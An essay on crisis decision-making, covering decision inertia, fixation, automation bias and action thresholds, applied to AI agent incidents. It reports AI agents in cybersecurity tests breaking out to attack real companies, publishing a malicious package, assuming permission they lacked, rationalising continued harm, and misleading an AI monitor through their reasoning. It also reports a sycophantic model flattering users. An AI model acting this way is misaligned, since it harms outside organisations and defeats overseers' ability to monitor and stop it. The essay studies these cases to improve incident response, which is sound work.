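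In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues studied cases where people keep deliberating over bad options when they need to choose and further thought adds nothing. This differs from putting a decision off because the person is working hard on the problem the whole time. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes a loop in which people assess the situation, generate options, evaluate them and start again, until the chance to act has gone.

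Alison and colleagues looked for inertia in a two-day exercise with 194 participants from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services. In the scenario, two aircraft collided over a city, one hitting a block of flats and the other a power station. The agencies sent about twice as many messages within their own organisations as to one another, and they asked for information far more often than they recorded decisions or actions. The researchers had predicted that agencies would talk to each other less about a problem when it had no deadline, involved many agencies or lacked a clear overall goal. The results were in the predicted direction, but they covered only six problems and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27). Counting messages is also an indirect way to detect inertia, since agencies have good reasons to ask questions early in a disaster.

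*How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) reports that when a problem in the exercise needed more than two agencies, the agencies were more likely to act successfully if they felt short of time.

*Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, by Power and Alison, helps explain what people get stuck on. It draws on interviews with 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, each with at least 15 years' service. Laboratory studies usually find that people fear causing harm by acting more than they fear causing it by doing nothing, but these commanders feared both, because acting was their job. A crew they sent in might die, but so might the people inside if they waited. They also worried about being blamed afterwards. Many said their sense of responsibility helped them choose in the end. The commanders felt that too much time pressure made choosing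 harder, while the exercise suggests that too little does as well. Power and Alison didn't count how many commanders raised each concern, so the interviews can't show how common inertia is.

An AI incident can easily lead to decision inertia. Stopping a long training run may waste a lot of money, while leaving it running may let an agent reach somebody else's systems. Several teams may have a say, and there may be no deadline for deciding. A commander can set one by announcing, for example, that the run will stop in 30 minutes unless somebody gives a good reason to continue.

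### Grenfell Tower and the standard plan

A commander can also act promptly on a plan that no longer fits the situation. On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor flat at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The standard advice to residents in a high-rise fire was to "stay put", because the walls and doors of each flat should hold a fire in until firefighters put it out. Residents of other flats are then safer at home than on a smoky staircase, but only while the building contains the fire.

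The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report (2019) concluded that commanders could and should have abandoned the "stay put" advice between 01:30 and 01:50, when the fire was clearly out of control. Control room staff began telling callers to leave at 02:35, and the commander at the tower revoked the advice at 02:47. The inquiry thought an earlier evacuation would probably have saved lives.

The first commanders were experienced, but the inquiry found that nobody had trained them to recognise when a tower needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. They seem to have been unable to conceive of the whole building failing. In Klein's terms, the fire violated many of their expectancies, but they had no other type of situation to match it to. This could plausibly lead to fixation, which means keeping a situation assessment after the evidence goes against it. Their case also fits Klein's review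 of 25 poor decisions, in which lack of experience was by far the most common cause. In a few other cases, the person had all the information but explained away each clue.

The commanders had reason to fear an evacuation. They would have had to bring hundreds of people down a single staircase that was filling with smoke, with no way to speak to all of them at once. The inquiry also judged them with hindsight, but anyone in the street that night could see flames climbing past floor after floor.

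Stress may make people stick to procedure. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, ran 43 British commanders through two simulated incidents. In one, children had fallen into a sinkhole, and national guidance allowed commanders to depart from the standard procedure to save life. Only 10 did. In the other, a contained fire in a flat threatened nobody, and the guidance gave no reason to depart from the procedure, yet 23 did. Blood tests suggested that the sinkhole was more stressful, and the researchers think stress made commanders more likely to follow the procedure. A simpler possible explanation is that some commanders thought departing from it at the sinkhole was a bad idea, because it meant lowering a firefighter with equipment that couldn't pull anyone back up. At the flat, it meant sending in one crew without a second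 to protect it.

OpenAI's test, like "stay put", depended on the assumption that a barrier would hold. Staff could leave dangerous agents running as long as the sandbox contained them, just as residents could stay at home as long as the walls contained the fire. By June 27, the assumption about the sandbox was already failing. A written plan should state the assumption it depends on and the observation that would show it to be false, because it is hard to work this out during an incident.

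### When to trust intuition

Klein's admiration for expert judgement put him at odds with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for documenting errors in human judgement. In 2009 the two published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to work out when each of them was right. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only when two conditions hold. The situation must offer regular cues, so that the same signs usually mean the same thing, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence isn't a reliable guide, since people can be just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

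Firefighting often provides both reliable cues and quick feedback. Klein and colleagues describe a commander at a plastics factory who knew that smoke turns whitish within 30 to 60 seconds once water reaches the source of a fire. The smoke didn't turn whitish, so within about a minute he knew he was wrong about the fire's location and concluded that it was further inside.

Poor feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true.

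The evidence closest to AI incidents comes from engineers who repair websites. John Allspaw, then a technology executive at the online marketplace Etsy, studied one outage there for his 2015 thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*. He found that the engineers first looked for a recent software change that might explain the fault. When they found none, they considered any other cause they could think of. They favored the explanation that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent problem or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. They relied more on colleagues than on automated tests to check their code fixes.

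This looks a lot like recognition, which suits engineers at a busy website because they change the software constantly, see many small failures and can often tell within minutes whether undoing a change has helped. One outage at one company is weak evidence, though, and later research hasn't filled the gap. For instance, Marisa Grayson's *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* (2019) draws on four incidents at web companies but focuses on how engineers form and test explanations, not on how they choose what to do.

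AI incidents only partly meet the first condition. Some cues reliably show that a barrier has failed, whichever model is running, such as an administrator account that nobody created or internet traffic from a machine that should have no internet access. Cues about an agent's intentions are much less regular. The port sweep in June could be read either way, and habits that engineers learn from one model may not hold for its successor a few months later. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can have expertise in one part of their job and none in another. It may therefore be right to trust a security engineer's feeling that "something has got out" but not the same engineer's feeling that "it's only doing its task".

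Feedback is the bigger problem. Few responders have handled more than one or two control incidents, and the results can take months to arrive, as they did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The feedback is also lopsided, because a responder who stops a harmless run hears about the wasted money the same day, while one who lets a dangerous run continue may hear nothing for weeks and will probably count the decision as a success. Over a year of alerts, that would train responders to leave runs going.

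Allspaw's finding about what comes to mind most easily suggests another risk. Security staff have mostly dealt with human intruders, so a server with a strange new account will remind them of a break-in. That may be why OpenAI's repairs in early July were better suited to a human intruder than to a test that could produce new intruders.

Klein thinks that people should compare options when they lack experience, have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others or need to reconcile different priorities. The decision to restart a stopped test usually meets all four conditions, and once responders have cut the agents off, taking a day to compare options does little harm beyond the delay.

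## How do teams work out what is happening from ambiguous evidence?

Recognition helps commanders only if they recognise the situation correctly. At Grenfell, the commanders could see the flames climbing but had no explanation of the fire that implied the building should be evacuated. In an AI incident, the first evidence is often a handful of log entries that fit several explanations, so the team has to assess the situation from very little evidence.

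### How an assessment forms

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: noticing the relevant facts (perception), understanding what they mean together (comprehension) and foreseeing what will happen next (projection). On June 27, OpenAI's responders noticed the port sweep and understood how the agents were using Artifactory. If poor awareness explains why they advised letting the test run, they probably failed at projection.

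Failures to perceive or understand a situation seem to be more common than failures to predict how it will develop, at least in hospitals. For *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), two experts reviewed incident reports from German hospitals. They found errors of perception in 38% of cases, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12%. The figure for projection may be too low, because someone who has missed a fact can't go on to make a wrong prediction from it.

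People don't move through these levels in order. As Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* points out, they go back and look for data that would confirm or contradict what they already think. Saying that a team "lost situation awareness" may mean little more than that the team was wrong.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick studied how people work out what kind of situation they are in, which he called sensemaking. People act, see what happens, and arrive at a plausible account that lets them carry on together. His best-known example, from a 1993 essay, is the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 men in Montana in August 1949.

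The firefighters who parachuted in expected a "ten o'clock fire", one they could control by ten the next morning. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat, and another man took photographs. Weick thought this reassured the rest of the crew that the fire was routine. Then they found the fire ahead of them, blocking their way to the river. Dodge turned the crew around, told them to drop their tools, and lit a second fire in the grass. He lay down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn, and called the others to join him, but nobody did. Dodge survived, and two other men reached safety over the ridge.

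Weick argued that when the men were ordered to drop their tools, they lost the roles that made them a crew, so they had no reason to follow a leader whose next act looked insane. He relied mainly on Norman Maclean's book about the fire, and nobody can know what the dead men were thinking. But the same thing could happen to a crisis team. An engineer who finds a test still running may assume that somebody has judged it safe, and a commander who has understood something new has to explain it before anyone will act on it.

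Gary Klein and colleagues described the process more precisely in their data-frame theory, published in 2007. A frame is a story, map or script that connects the facts. A few early cues suggest a frame, and the frame determines which further facts people look for and notice. When something doesn't fit, people can explain it away, compare the frame with a rival, or replace it.

Teams are often right to explain away a warning sign, because instruments fail and alarms go off when nothing is wrong. So advice to "keep an open mind" is less useful than it sounds. Jenny Rudolph studied anaesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency and found that the most successful ones committed early to a plausible diagnosis and then tested it, while those who drifted from one diagnosis to another did badly.

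### Three forms of fixation

The opposite danger is fixation, in which a team fails to revise a mistaken assessment as new evidence arrives. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) applies the term only when the team had an opportunity to revise. The first assessment usually fits what people know at the time, and the error comes from missing or discounting later evidence.

The researchers Véronique De Keyser and David Woods identified three patterns:

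- **"This and nothing else."** The team sticks to one explanation or strategy, repeating the same action or rechecking the same data even though it isn't working.
- **"Everything but that."** The team jumps between many explanations and never considers the correct one.
- **"Everything is O.K."** The team explains away one sign of trouble after another.

Hugging Face's first notice suggested two possible sources for its attacker and omitted the real one, another company's safety test. That resembles "everything but that", but Hugging Face wasn't fixated, since it changed its account within days. OpenAI's advice on June 27 looks more like "everything is O.K.", as it is easy to explain away an agent attacking things during a hacking test.

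Teams are more likely to fixate on a wrong answer in what researchers call a garden-path problem, where strong early cues point to that answer and weaker, later ones point to the right one. But teams can also go wrong when the cues are meant to be clear. *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* describes a simulated heart attack during a caesarean section in which two teams settled on a different diagnosis, although the designers had tried to make the signs obvious. A misleading start doesn't always delay the right answer, however. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* describes a randomised simulation in which the framing of a handover made no difference to how quickly doctors found the correct diagnosis.

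### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic's assessment of its own models changed over several months during an investigation in 2026. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. It found three incidents the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed the activity.

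In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The three incidents went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one's.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
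- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. It had good reasons for this view, since it had told the models something false and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

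But some of the contrary evidence was already in the July report. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet it was using was not real. Anthropic said this behaviour fell short, but kept the operational explanation.

By August 31, the diagnosis had changed to an operational failure and two faults in the models, as described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, described both faults in detail. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

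The number of incidents had also changed. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January, three months before the earliest incidents in the July report. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

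### Which evidence separated the explanations?

To find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did, Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with the evidence altered. The competing explanations predicted different results for these reruns. Rereading the transcripts could not have settled the question, because a model that believed it was in a simulation would write that it was, and a model that was rationalising might write the same thing.

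| Test on Mythos 5 | Result | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Show separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems; during the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at 1% of its actions | The evidence was too ambiguous to interpret |
| Add stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model chose its plan | It admitted this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, much as before | The model went ahead only because it saw no sign that the internet was real |
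| State outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns | The model would have attacked whatever it knew |
| Remind the model which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier | The model simply ignored instructions |

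The first two results weaken the July diagnosis the most. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it without the task history, and stronger evidence changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. The last result suggests that the model's own recent activity helped keep it on the same course.

The same method changed Anthropic's view of the research model. In July, the company had been somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been luck, which nobody could have known from reading that run alone.

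The explanation for Opus 4.7 was different. It already accepted that its target was real, and adding a record of the company's registration barely changed how often it took some action against the target (about 69% of unaltered reruns and 67% with the record). A notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, which a single diagnosis for all three incidents would have missed.

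These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to grade the answers. The reruns started partway through a transcript, so the model may sometimes have been continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in it. Tools for reading the model's internal activity provided only weak evidence that it doubted its own account. Anthropic also never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

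Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and blames its wish to disclose quickly. It was right to disclose quickly, because the affected organisations needed to know what had happened to their systems, but it could have told them that while leaving the cause open. Still, it corrected the diagnosis within six weeks, even though the new one was less flattering to its product.

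A separate incident had already made the operational explanation look incomplete, because it could not be blamed on an accidental internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

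Newer Claude models behave better in simulated versions of these incidents, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models are better trained or can tell that they are being tested. Both explanations predict good results in a simulation, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is correct.

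### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had a simpler version of this problem in April 2025, when it was about to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update on April 24 and 25.

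By Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version and finished about a day later.

The favourable numbers were weak evidence about whether the model was sycophantic, because none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. People also tend to like being flattered, so a sycophantic model might well do better with users than an honest one. The testers were a bit like Klein's fire officer, who left a house because something seemed wrong, before he knew what it was. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, so there isn't enough evidence to say that unease should always block a release. But the testers' unease should at least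 have made somebody ask whether the numbers could have revealed the problem.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Intelligence agencies have a formal method for comparing explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts draw a grid of explanations and evidence, mark where each piece of evidence conflicts with an explanation, and choose the explanation with the fewest conflicts. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for the explanation they already favour.

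Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in it. All 50 then decided which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. The trained analysts chose correctly 36% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

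The method leaves out how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in, which mattered in this task. The correct answer was the Conda, who made up 30% of the population, although the Dengo made up 45%. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. The odds of Conda against Dengo started at 30 to 45, and the evidence favoured the Conda by about 2.2 to 1, which brought the odds to 46 to 31. A third tribe, the Acanda, fitted the evidence about as well as the Conda but made up only 5% of the population, so anyone who ignored the population figures would have had trouble telling those two tribes apart. Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the figures, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

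The trained analysts paid more attention to which facts were informative. But they were less consistent in scoring the evidence, and only 16 of the 25 reached a conclusion that matched their own working. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities from the same exercise and also found no benefit from the method.

Dhami and colleagues may be too pessimistic in expecting the method to do even worse on messy real problems. The exercise supplied all four explanations, so it couldn't test whether writing out a list helps a team think of one it has missed. A crisis team could reasonably keep the list and drop the scoring. It could also ask how it would treat a piece of evidence if that evidence pointed the other way, a simpler habit that Dhami and colleagues recommend. In a 1984 experiment, asking this made people less likely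 to dismiss evidence they disliked.

Klein's own remedy is the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produce more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. Supporters often cite it as proof that premortems make people better at predicting failure, but the researchers didn't check whether the reasons were right. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did, which is useful only if the plan deserves less confidence. A premortem takes only a few minutes, though, so a team may as well try one on its diagnosis, by imagining that it has since withdrawn the explanation and writing down what it overlooked.

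A team can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more widely when they faced somebody who really disagreed than somebody playing the part. Anthropic says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A commander whose colleagues already disagree should hear from them before appointing a devil's advocate.

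Bringing in a newcomer is probably the best-supported remedy for fixation. *Behind Human Error* reports that teams usually need someone with a fresh point of view to free them from a wrong assessment. This finding comes from observing teams rather than from a controlled trial, and newcomers who were wrong may have been less memorable. Preparing for an outsider can also help. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

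An outsider can assess only what the company provides. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't remove anything. Still, if a report leaves out a crucial log, an outside reader has no way to notice. Anthropic's September agreement with METR is much broader and covers access to transcripts and employees.

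### Can responders trust AI tools?

No team can read 481 million transcripts, so responders have to use AI. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. They may miss something the machine didn't flag or accept its wrong answers.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events noticed only 59%, although their instruments were working perfectly.

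Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was accurate and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

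Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from being misled by its advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had doctors diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial had only 44 participants, and a written case is less stressful than a live emergency. But people responding to AI incidents will often be in a worse position than these doctors, because they may only have time to read an AI system's summary of the evidence.

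People can also trust a machine too little. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. *Behind Human Error* discusses what evidence should be enough to overrule a machine, using the example of a device that measures blood oxygen. The device can be unreliable when little blood is reaching the skin, so a doctor who knows this can judge when to doubt a low reading.

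AI monitors can be misled by the reasoning of the model they are checking. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript in 2026. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it accepted that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's transcript, the actions alone didn't trigger an alarm, and the monitor raised one only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. A company would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person look at the cases where the results differ.

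Questioning the model directly is even less reliable. When Anthropic paused the transcripts and asked the models what they were doing, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Opus 4.7 usually said it was authorised to attack its target, but when asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it wasn't authorised. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was private, and 13% otherwise. When it admitted a risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. A responder who asks a single leading question may just get the answer that the question suggests. Responders should therefore ask in several ways, and give more weight to what the model does when they change its circumstances than to what it says.

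A model used to investigate itself may overlook its own mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of Claude, and the outside investigators at OpenAI similarly had to rely partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, and so would running one on the victim's own machines, as Hugging Face did.

It also helps to test the searcher on cases with known answers. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. If the scan had a 30% chance of missing each incident, it would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Before a search, a company could plant several dozen invented incidents among its transcripts, including some in which the model gives a persuasive innocent explanation. It could also have people read a random sample of the transcripts the search did not flag.

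## When should a team act before it knows the cause?

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests before it knew that its models had attacked real companies, and it took weeks to work out why they had. Crisis teams often have to act before they know what happened or why, and stopping can be the right decision even when the team thinks nothing is wrong.

Doctors also have to decide whether to act before they are certain of the cause. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat suspected malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it isn't very likely, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before ordering chemotherapy. The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

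### What an alert means

Suppose a company runs hacking tests on AI agents. In 1 of every 1,000 runs, the agents escape and start attacking other people's systems. A monitoring tool raises an alert in 90% of these emergencies and in 2% of harmless runs. The alert has just gone off.

When the alert goes off, the chance of a real emergency is only about 4.3%, even though the alert catches 90% of emergencies. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 would be real emergencies, and 90 of those would set off the alert. Of the 99,900 harmless runs, 1,998 would set it off too, so only 90 of the 2,088 alerts would be real.

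Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of an emergency start at 1 to 999. The alert is 45 times as likely in an emergency as in a harmless run (90% divided by 2%), so the odds rise to 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22.

### The action threshold

Suppose that a needless stop costs the company $0.2 million in wasted computing and delay. Call this C. Stopping a real emergency averts $20 million of harm, after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. Call this B. If p is the probability of a real emergency, the average gain from stopping is:

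p × B − (1 − p) × C

The expected net benefit of stopping is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C). Here the threshold is 0.2/20.2, or about 1%. After the alert, the probability of a real problem is 4.3%, so the team should stop the run even though the alarm is probably false. Continuing would cost about $860,000 per alert on average, compared with $190,000 for stopping.

If a commander waits to act until an emergency is more likely than not, they are using a threshold of 50%. That threshold makes sense only if a needless stop is as bad as the emergency.

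B includes only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If an agent finished its attack a month ago and is doing nothing now, B may be close to zero.

Few teams will have dollar figures to put into the formula. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange it for doctors who also lack them. They divide the probability that nothing is wrong by the probability that something is, which gives the smallest ratio of B to C that would justify acting. In the example, this is 0.957/0.043, or about 22. The team can then ask whether a real emergency would be at least 22 times as bad as a needless stop, which is often easy to answer. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 could have asked a question like this without knowing why the agents were misbehaving.

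People's intuitive thresholds for acting tend to be much higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis without a firm diagnosis. The calculated threshold was around a 2% to 3% chance of tuberculosis, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to harm from a treatment they ordered than to harm from a disease they left untreated. In a Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which explains only part of the gap. Doctors may also consider things the formula leaves out, such as the strain on a poor clinic.

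Doctors adjust in the right direction when more is at stake, treating at a lower probability of disease. In a South African study that used invented cases of patients with HIV, doctors would treat for tuberculosis once its probability reached about 80% in a stable hospital patient, but 3.4% in an unstable one. People responding to AI incidents may well be as reluctant to act as doctors are, because their feedback is so lopsided.

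### Checking before stopping

The team could also investigate first. The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when this is sensible in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They replaced the single threshold with two. A doctor should do nothing below the testing threshold, treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and test in between, letting the result decide. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision, and the benefit of that change is called the value of information.

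Suppose an engineer can check instantly, at no cost, whether the agents have reached the internet. The check detects 95% of real emergencies but also gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless runs. The thresholds are:

- **Testing threshold:** (0.10 × C) / (0.10 × C + 0.95 × B), or about 0.1%
- **Test-treatment threshold:** (0.90 × C) / (0.90 × C + 0.05 × B), or about 15%

If the probability of an emergency is 4.3%, the team should check. A clean result would lower it to about 0.25%, below the 1% action threshold, so the run could continue.

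A weaker check might be useless. If it detected only 70% of emergencies, the probability of an emergency would still be about 1.5% after a clean result. The team would have to stop regardless of the result, so it should skip the check and stop at once.

These figures assume that errors in the check and the alert are independent. If both rely on the same log, and the log is wrong, a clean result is much weaker evidence of a false alarm.

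They also treat the check as giving a yes or no. Many checks give a graded result, such as the number of unfamiliar addresses an agent has contacted, and the best cut-off depends on how worried the team already is. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

The bigger problem is that checks take time. Suppose instead that the check is conclusive but takes an hour, with the agents still running. If the run is harmless, waiting saves the $0.2 million cost of a needless stop. If the emergency is real, waiting allows another hour of harm, H. Waiting is therefore better only if:

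0.043 × H < 0.957 × $0.2 million

Checking first is therefore better only if H is less than about $4.4 million. The team should check first if the agents would do their $20 million of damage evenly over ten hours, but stop them immediately if they would do it over two. If the check catches only 95% of emergencies, the limit falls to about $3.2 million.

Harm rarely occurs at a steady rate. An agent may spend five hours looking for a password and then do all the damage in ten minutes, so the team should consider what the agent could do in the next hour, even if it did nothing harmful in the last one. If the team still doesn't know the cause when that hour ends, it needs a separate reason to wait another. Otherwise it can easily fall into decision inertia, where it keeps investigating and puts off the decision.

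### Partial containment

The team can also look for a cheaper way to contain the agents. Suppose blocking the agents' network access costs $20,000 if the alarm is false and averts $15 million of harm if it is real. The action threshold for the block is only 0.13%, so the team could justify it with much weaker evidence than this alert. If the block cost less than about $15,000, it would be worth imposing on every run before any alert, which is essentially the argument for using a sandbox.

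Blocking the network also gives the team time for the one-hour check. If the block prevents three-quarters of the harm, blocking and then checking is better than a full stop as long as the agents would otherwise do less than about $16 million of damage an hour. Without the block, the limit was $4.4 million an hour.

A good first step is one the team can undo if the alarm turns out to be false, such as pausing a run. Waiting risks losses that the team can't undo, such as stolen data. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies in four other countries. As quoted by the AI company TinyFish, it tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that after the attack the company quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of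 its training runs. Both were partial measures that it could reverse later.

Blocking one route out will avert much less harm than a team expects if the agents have another. OpenAI blocked a known route on July 5, and the agents were back on the internet three days later. A team that isn't sure what the agents can reach should assume that partial containment will do less than it appears to.

### What the numbers leave out

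The rate of real emergencies is usually the least certain figure. Models reached real systems in about 1 in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 5 of AISI's runs. The alert in the example would mean about a 0.2% chance of an emergency at the first rate and 92% at the second. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they show how much the answer depends on which past runs the team compares with its own.

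The team may not need a precise estimate of how often real emergencies occur. With the costs in the example, stopping is right as long as they occur in more than about 1 in 4,500 runs, and it is easier to judge whether the rate is above that threshold than to estimate it exactly. The team can find thresholds for the other figures in the same way. For instance, if emergencies occur in 1 in 1,000 runs, the alert could go off in up to 9% of harmless runs and still justify stopping.

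Extreme losses are harder to handle. Suppose one real emergency in 1,000 would cost $20 billion. That possibility adds $20 million to the average harm, doubling B, even though the team will probably never see such a case. Nobody has good data on losses like these, so whoever imagines the worst outcome can justify stopping in almost any situation. But it is worse to leave these losses out because they are hard to estimate, since that treats them as impossible. The problem is most serious when the countermeasure could itself do enormous damage, as some government countermeasures could.

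The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counted only the $2 million of the $20 million that it expected to bear itself, its threshold would rise to about 9%, and it would let the run continue. Much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on outsiders, while the company bears almost the entire cost of a needless stop. Managers should therefore include harm to outsiders in B and set B before an incident, because a research team facing a deadline has a strong incentive to underestimate it.

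A team that stops after every alert will also stop unnecessarily 22 times for each real emergency. This is still worthwhile, because the unnecessary stops cost about $4.4 million and the necessary one averts $20 million of harm. But staff may start to ignore the alerts. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. The team can count lost trust as part of C, though in the example stopping remains the right choice unless C exceeds $0.9 million. Telling staff in advance that most stops will prove unnecessary would help, as would using a cheap measure first where one exists.

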